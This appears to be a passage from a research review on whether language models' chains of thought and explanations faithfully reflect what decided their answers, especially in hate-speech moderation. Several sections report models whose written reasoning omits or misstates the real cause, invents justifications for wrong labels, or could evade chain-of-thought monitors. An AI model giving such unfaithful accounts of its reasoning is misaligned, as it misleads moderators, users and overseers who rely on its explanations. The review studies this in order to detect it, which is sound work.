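On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the interrupted model gave the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe and the reader of the text improved as the chain grew, with a value near 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two improved somewhat differently even on the hard questions.

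On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Throughout, the probe gave more than 90% probability to the option the model finally chose. By contrast, on a question about Python, the probe's top answer fit Python 2 until the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3. Then both the text and the probe switched answers. In general, second thoughts were about half as common in chains where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, so an expression of doubt is some evidence of real uncertainty.

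When a model settles on an answer early, its stated reasons can still be true, just as a person who recognizes a quotation at a glance can correctly explain how they knew it. But the steps written after that didn't produce the decision, and a reader who sees the model weigh four options may wrongly conclude that the case was close. Guard models may behave similarly, since new chains of thought changed only about 5% of the verdicts in Na's test.

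Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributes. They had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from every point in the chain and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step t is

P(same answer | prompt, steps 1 to t) − P(same answer | prompt, steps 1 to t − 1)

A step counted as consequential if it changed this probability by more than 0.1. In the experiment closest to moderation, Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 stories whose authors were in the wrong by strong community consensus. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases without a cue and in 95% when the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong. With the cue, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. Sometimes even the steps that mentioned the cue did not change the probability, so those chains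 disclosed the cause of the decision without contributing to it.

This model is tiny by current standards. Also, as Du and colleagues point out, a step can be necessary without being consequential in this sense. If a model would write the same correct step every time, the probability is already high before the step appears. The measure therefore shows where a decision could still have gone another way, but it doesn't show which steps the model could do without.

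### Can readers pick out the steps that matter?

If only some steps matter, a reader needs to know which ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with university degrees on reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 questions marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the marked sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

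In a problem about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, the marked sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first. Most readers would probably expect the marked sentence to depend on the one that restates the problem.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. Removing the sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the model might still have reached the same total. The participants were predicting how the text would continue, not what caused the answer, so their low score doesn't show that they would also misjudge what decided a case.

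Du and colleagues measured how sentences in the reasoning affected the answer, and had language models judge which ones mattered. In one geometry problem, two sentences looked almost equally important. Both began with "Alternatively" and suggested looking for an error, but one had no effect, while the other led the model to misplace a point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. The best untrained judge, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored far below the highest score the data allowed. Training helped, mainly with chains that ended in wrong answers. Even trained judges found few of the steps that mattered in chains that ended in correct answers.

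These results also raise doubts about the expert labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. The experts agreed well with each other, but experts can agree and still be wrong about what happened inside the model.

### Incomplete but still informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the disclosure tests are too strict because a short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their own tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains left out the hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model. The hint had evidently influenced the answer partly through the chain, even though the chain didn't mention it, as in the example of the note about an earlier removal.

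They also had the models write many chains for the same question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain has the same independent chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>16</sup>

This reaches 90% when p is only about 13%. A moderator who reads the one chain attached to a decision would then usually miss the hint. For hints hidden in data or in a visual pattern, writing more chains hardly helped.

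METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes a stronger case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It compares the chain to a scratchpad, which a model uses when a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. The hints in the earlier experiments were so simple that the model could use them without writing about them. METR therefore gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, together with clues that took some work to decipher. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a certain sentence plus 4,002.

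To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve them without writing any reasoning. METR classed a clue as trivial if the model gave the right answer a probability of 99% or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

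This standard is deliberately looser than requiring disclosure. For the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a chain passes if the model claims it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The dream is made up, but a reader can still follow the calculation. METR also built a detector that read the chains. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It worked almost as well on trivial clues, which the models often did not mention.

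Emmons and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) says they attribute the failures to reasoning that the model writes after it has settled on an answer. They argue that a chain becomes informative when the model needs it. The later paper limits that argument by reporting cases in which the model demonstrably needed its chain to reach the answer, but the chain still didn't reveal the behavior the researchers were looking for. A chain has to contain enough to reach the answer, which may be less than a reader wants to know.

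### Which side does a moderation label fall on?

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and mathematics. How far it applies to moderation depends largely on whether the model needs its chain of thought to label a post. Researchers have also begun to test explanations in moderation, as in *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026).

A trained guard model's written reasoning probably doesn't show what decided an ordinary case. Na's labels-only model did as well as the version that wrote out its reasoning, so ordinary cases resemble the recall questions in *Reasoning Theater* more than its science problems.

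Other cases seem to require written reasoning. Qwen3-4B responded to the deletion of a rule more often when it reasoned first, and it flagged far more implied hostility when the prompt included the missing inference. When a model has to combine several rules or reconstruct an argument, its chain of thought is more likely to contain the steps that led to the label.

METR's reassuring results apply only partly, even to these cases. Its problems had whole-number answers that a model could hardly guess, and a model that used a clue left out the long derivation a real solution would need, which made its use of the clue easier to detect. A moderation label usually has only two values, and a four-sentence chain of thought looks complete whatever prompted it. A swear word, a dialect or the name of a group can change the label without the model having to work anything out in writing.

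A chain of thought can be better evidence of how a model applied a policy than of why it read the post as it did. Suppose the policy bans abuse but allows people to report it. The model may need to write out the rule and its exception to combine them correctly, and a reader can check that part against the policy. But the model can judge in one step whether a post containing an insult reports it or endorses it, and the chain may contain only the result. If the writer's dialect made the post seem hostile, the model will probably write that the post is hostile, without mentioning the dialect, and then apply the rules correctly.

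METR's method for sorting clues could be adapted to sort posts. If a model labels the bus-stop post "acceptable" with 99% probability when classifying it directly, it didn't need the chain it writes when asked to reason. If the probability is 55% without a chain and 95% after one, the chain probably decided the label, and its steps are worth examining closely. The comparison works only with a model that can answer without reasoning.

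## Can moderators and users rely on the explanation of a decision?

A moderator who reviews a flagged post, or a user who appeals a removal, usually sees a single explanation and can't rerun the model to find out what decided the case. The platform can rerun the model with part of the post hidden or changed, see whether the label changes, and compare the result with the reasons the model gave.

### Hiding the quoted words

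HateXScore, which Hu and Lee introduced in January 2026, rates a model's explanation of a hate speech label on four points:

1. Conclusion: 1 if the explanation states whether the post is hateful, otherwise 0.
2. Quotation: how much the words that the explanation quotes from the post affect the verdict.
3. Target group: 1 if the explanation names a protected group, from a list that the platform can replace with its own.
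4. Consistency: for a hateful verdict, 1 if the quotation score is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a group.

The overall score is the average of the four. To calculate the quotation score, a program masks the quoted words and has the model estimate again how likely the post is to be hateful. For a hateful verdict, the score is

|p<sub>original</sub> − p<sub>masked</sub>|

For a harmless verdict, it is 1 minus this difference. An explanation that quotes nothing, or quotes the entire post, scores 0.

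Suppose a post calls people of some nationality "vermin", the model puts the probability of hate at 0.90, and its explanation quotes that word. With the word hidden, the probability drops to 0.35. The quotation score is 0.55, the explanation passes the consistency check, and the overall score is (1 + 0.55 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.89. If the probability had dropped only to 0.80, the quotation score would be 0.10, the explanation would fail the consistency check, and the overall score would be 0.53. (The numbers are invented.)

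Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets. These are some of the results for HateCheck, where most of the hate is open, and Latent Hatred, where most of it is implied:

| Model | HateCheck: quotation | HateCheck: overall | Latent Hatred: quotation | Latent Hatred: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
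| Gemma 27B | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Implied hate lowered the quotation scores of the three best models, but not those of the other two. Mistral 7B labelled 85% of the HateCheck sentences correctly, but the words it quoted usually had little effect on its label. A larger model did not necessarily quote better. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 0.31 for Gemma 2B to 0.57 for Gemma 27B, while the quotation score rose only from 0.29 to 0.37.

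The scores for harmless verdicts are hard to interpret. The printed consistency rule requires a harmless verdict to have a quotation score below 0.3 and no named group, but quoting words that have no effect produces a score near 1. The published results don't fit this rule. In one run, GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 imply that it judged all but about 30 of 1,592 posts harmless. Its explanations named a group 85% of the time, yet 99.6% of them passed the consistency check. The program probably doesn't apply the rule as printed.

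Three experts also rated 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, and HateXScore agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. When a model's label differed from the dataset's, the experts sided with the model in 74.8% of cases if its explanation scored above 0.5, and in only 22.7% if it scored lower. A platform could use the score to find labels worth rechecking. But the experts saw the explanation before they judged the post, so a well-written explanation may have swayed them.

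### What hiding words can miss

Hiding a word does not always reveal that it contributed to the verdict. If a post contains two insults and the explanation quotes only one, the probability may stay at 0.90 when that one is hidden, because the other is still there. The quotation score will then be 0, even though either insult would have been enough for the verdict.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a model wrongly flags the bus-stop post and quotes "called us" as evidence of hostility. Hiding those words might raise the probability of hate from 0.55 to 0.90, because they show that the writer is reporting the insult. The quotation score would be 0.35, high enough to pass, even though the quoted words made the verdict less likely.

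The test also doesn't check what the explanation says about the quoted words. One post in the study condemns the Ku Klux Klan and contains a derogatory phrase for poor white people, which the writer apparently directs at the Klan's members. The dataset labels the post harmless. A model apparently misread it as an attack on white people as a group, but its explanation received the top score on all four points. The score did fall, to 0.5, when Hu and Lee replaced the quoted phrase with one that was not in the post, or removed the reference to white people.

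### Which facts changed the answer?

An explanation may also leave out the real cause, and hiding the words it does quote won't reveal the omission. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, start from the question instead of the explanation:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as two people's ages or what they were doing.
2. It rewrites the question several times, each time removing or changing one concept.
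3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. For each concept, the researchers compare how much changing it affected the answers with how often the explanations cited it as a reason.

They measure the effect of a concept with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The faithfulness of the explanations is then

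F = correlation(effect of each concept, how often the explanations cite it)

A value near 1 means the explanations cite the influential concepts most often, while a negative value means they tend to cite the less influential ones.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. These are the results for two models, both now old:

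| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

Both models almost always gave the sensible answer, "undetermined", on the grounds that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous as before. Mentioning a rich and a poor man had apparently made the models cautious, but this reason never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations. A moderation model could similarly flag a post because it names a religion but cite the post's angry tone as the reason.

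The correlation for GPT-4o in this table is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 (90% interval −0.92 to 0.28), which differs because their method also draws on the other questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations hardly ever cited wealth, so a model can score high while its explanations leave out something important.

Across 30 questions about social stereotypes, faithfulness ranged from 0.56 for GPT-4o to 0.75 for GPT-3.5. Across 30 medical questions, it ranged from 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.50 for GPT-3.5, with wide margins of error. In one medical case, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had far less effect.

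The method would suit an audit of moderation better than a check on every decision. If the bus-stop post contains five concepts, and the auditor writes one version with each concept removed and another with it replaced, there are 11 versions including the original. At 50 answers per version, the model must produce 550 answers. Some concepts are also hard to separate. Replacing "called us vermin" with "called them vermin" changes the target of the insult but also makes the writer a bystander instead of a victim. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts depend on each other.

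### Do some groups get worse explanations?

A model can make the same decision about two people but explain it well to only one of them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models on hiring, medical, credit and legal decisions. Each prompt stated the decision and asked only for an explanation. The prompts came in 400 pairs, and the two in each pair differed only in details such as a name that suggested the person's gender, race or religion.

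Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, which include length, tone and reading level. But the test used the absolute size of each difference, which is above zero whenever two texts differ. Two names from the same group would probably also have produced different texts, and the study did not test this.

The signed differences are more informative because they show which group got more. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for people with Muslim names gave about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for people with Christian names, though this comparison covers only 40 pairs. Differences by race were not significant. Four of the 25 signed comparisons that Veldanda reports were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

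Qwen3 32B accounts for some of the largest gaps. Its explanations differed in length by 74 words on average within a pair, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B, and some had fewer than ten words. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and removed any chain of thought before measuring the rest, so a long chain may have left little room for the explanation. Telling models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions to everyone in equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

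A platform could run a similar test on its removal notices by changing only the group named in a post. It should also compare pairs of names from the same group to see how much the notices vary anyway. A difference beyond that variation would matter because users who receive a vaguer notice have less to respond to in an appeal.

### When a good explanation misleads

In 2023, Wang, Hee and colleagues, in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested whether explanations can change people's judgment of a post. They had GPT-3, which is now very old, argue both sides of 100 tweets in two ways. For each tweet, it wrote a short, direct explanation of why the tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, and then a second pair with the prompt "Let's think step-by-step." The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through two crowdwork sites.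 Different people rated the tweets with no explanation, with one, or with a pair that argued both sides, on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful):

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled acceptable | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct: hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Direct: not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Step by step: hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step: not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |
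| Both direct explanations | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both step-by-step explanations | 3.13 | 4.11 |

Direct explanations for the wrong label moved ratings in the wrong direction by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Step-by-step explanations had a significant effect only when they supported the right label. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent a convoluted argument to defend a wrong label in steps, and that readers noticed. A current model may well defend a wrong label with a smoother argument.

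Readers did not reliably find the better argument more persuasive. For acceptable tweets, they rated the direct explanations of why the tweet was hateful 3.37 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and the explanations of why it was not hateful 3.03. In one of these tweets, the writer tells someone to ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. GPT-3 generated the explanation that this tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. Two of the three people who read this explanation first rated the tweet hateful, compared with one of the three who saw the tweet alone.

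The study's best-known result is that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation chose a different label from the majority of three other raters who saw none. The researchers chose the tweets so that the original annotators had split two to one on half of them. If two thirds of people favor one label on such a tweet, two panels of three will reach opposite majorities 38% of the time. Chance alone would then produce different labels for about 19% of all the tweets, so the changes in average ratings are much better evidence than the 20% figure that explanations can mislead.

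Wang and colleagues recommend showing both explanations side by side. In the table, doing so mostly returned ratings to where they were without any explanation. It kept a one-sided argument from swaying people, but the result doesn't show that they judged the tweets better. Two explanations also take time to read. The paired step-by-step explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters never scrolled to the end.

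### Marking the words in the post

Explanations can help professionals who know the policy well. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came without an explanation, and another third came with the text of the rule they had supposedly broken. In the last third, colored tags marked the target of the attack and the words that attacked it, with a note such as "dehumanizing comparison".

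The rule text made no difference to the moderators' speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. In eight hours of continuous work, a moderator could therefore judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the tags and three became slower, but all three had seen the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to the material.

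Some explanations were deliberately wrong. In each condition, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation whenever explanations were shown. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on these posts. The moderators may have resisted the errors because of their experience, because Calabrese and colleagues had told them to judge the post and not the explanation, or because a wrong tag is easy to spot next to the words it marks. Wang and colleagues' participants had no professional training and saw no tags.

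However, people had made these tags, not a model. The best model for the task at the time had an F1 of about 53%, and Calabrese and colleagues did not use it because wrong explanations would have kept them from measuring how useful correct ones are. The study therefore shows that a good explanation in the right format can save time, but not that models can produce one.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of model explanations in Google's own review process. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, picked out the words behind its verdict, and the review tool highlighted them in the post. Over two weeks, the reviewers' recall was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the previous two weeks, while their review time stayed about the same.

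These are large gains, but the comparison is weak. The reviewers had volunteered for the feature, there was no control group, and they saw different posts in the two periods, a little over 500 in each. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such help could bias reviewers toward agreeing with the model.

In both workplace studies, the explanation highlighted words in the post instead of presenting an argument, so a reviewer could check it at a glance. This works best when the violation is in the words, because an implied attack may contain nothing decisive to highlight. Highlighting can also mislead the reviewer. If a tool marks "vermin" in the bus-stop post but not "called us", it draws attention to the same word that misleads models.

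### Defending a wrong label

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek. One part looks up words in a list of derogatory terms, then has a language model reason step by step about whether the writer is using them offensively. The other has a model look for attacks on a group, with or without such terms. Eighteen people from organizations concerned with online safety labelled the test posts and rated the explanations.

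The researchers report that explanations of wrong labels tended to include extra material to justify the decision, some of it irrelevant. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic a post was. They don't report in the main text how often this happened, but the differences between English and Greek are consistent with this pattern. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, 92% of the flags were right in English and 75% in Greek. The average content rating fell from 4.24 out of 5 in English to 3.35 in Greek, while the fluency rating fell less, from 4.66 to 4.12, so a wrong explanation can still read well.

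These raters had an advantage over most users and moderators because they had already helped to label the posts and could compare the explanation with their own judgment. Length is a poor guide to an explanation's reliability here, as it was in the tests with hints, but someone who reads the explanation first may take the extra detail as a sign of care.

### What a duty to give reasons requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. A service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends the user's account, for illegal content or a breach of its terms must provide "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule in question, and why the content breaks it. It must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the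 decision. The whole statement must be specific enough for the user to do so effectively.

A statement of this kind justifies the decision by connecting the post to a rule, whereas a causal account describes what made the model choose the label. Suppose the platform removes the bus-stop post and writes, "Your post compares people to animals because of their origin." The user can reply that she was reporting what a stranger had said, and that the policy allows this. She doesn't need to know how the model works to win her appeal. The notice may still omit the real cause, for example a note in the prompt that the platform had removed another of her posts.

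A causal account alone wouldn't help her much either. If she read in the notice that the word "vermin" had raised the probability of a violation from 0.30 to 0.85, she would know what had influenced the model but not which rule she had supposedly broken or whether an exception applied.

Article 17 mainly requires a justification, not an experiment on the model or a copy of its chain of thought. The justification must include the facts that the platform relied on, which seems to rule out a reason invented afterward. A platform that has a model write its notices can't be sure it meets this requirement unless it has tested whether the stated facts affect the labels. The notice must also explain why the post breaks the rule, so sending only the rule's text would not be enough.

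Meta's Oversight Board has been collecting public comments on language models in content moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* in October 2026. The group expects that language models may improve the explanations users receive, but warns that hateful posts can use coded language. It gives the example of the juice box emoji, which some people use to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A notice that only cites the hate speech rule would baffle someone who used the emoji in a post about a child's lunch. If the notice states the coded meaning, the user can explain the misunderstanding.

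Appeals also depend on how the human reviewer uses the explanation. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, so qualified staff have to supervise the decision. A reviewer who starts with the model's argument may adopt it, as some of Wang and colleagues' participants did. Judging the post against the policy before reading the explanation would be safer, although none of these studies tested that order.

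An appeal can correct one wrong label without revealing a pattern of errors. If a model flags posts in a dialect too often, each notice may cite a real rule and a real phrase from the post, and each user may see only an isolated mistake.
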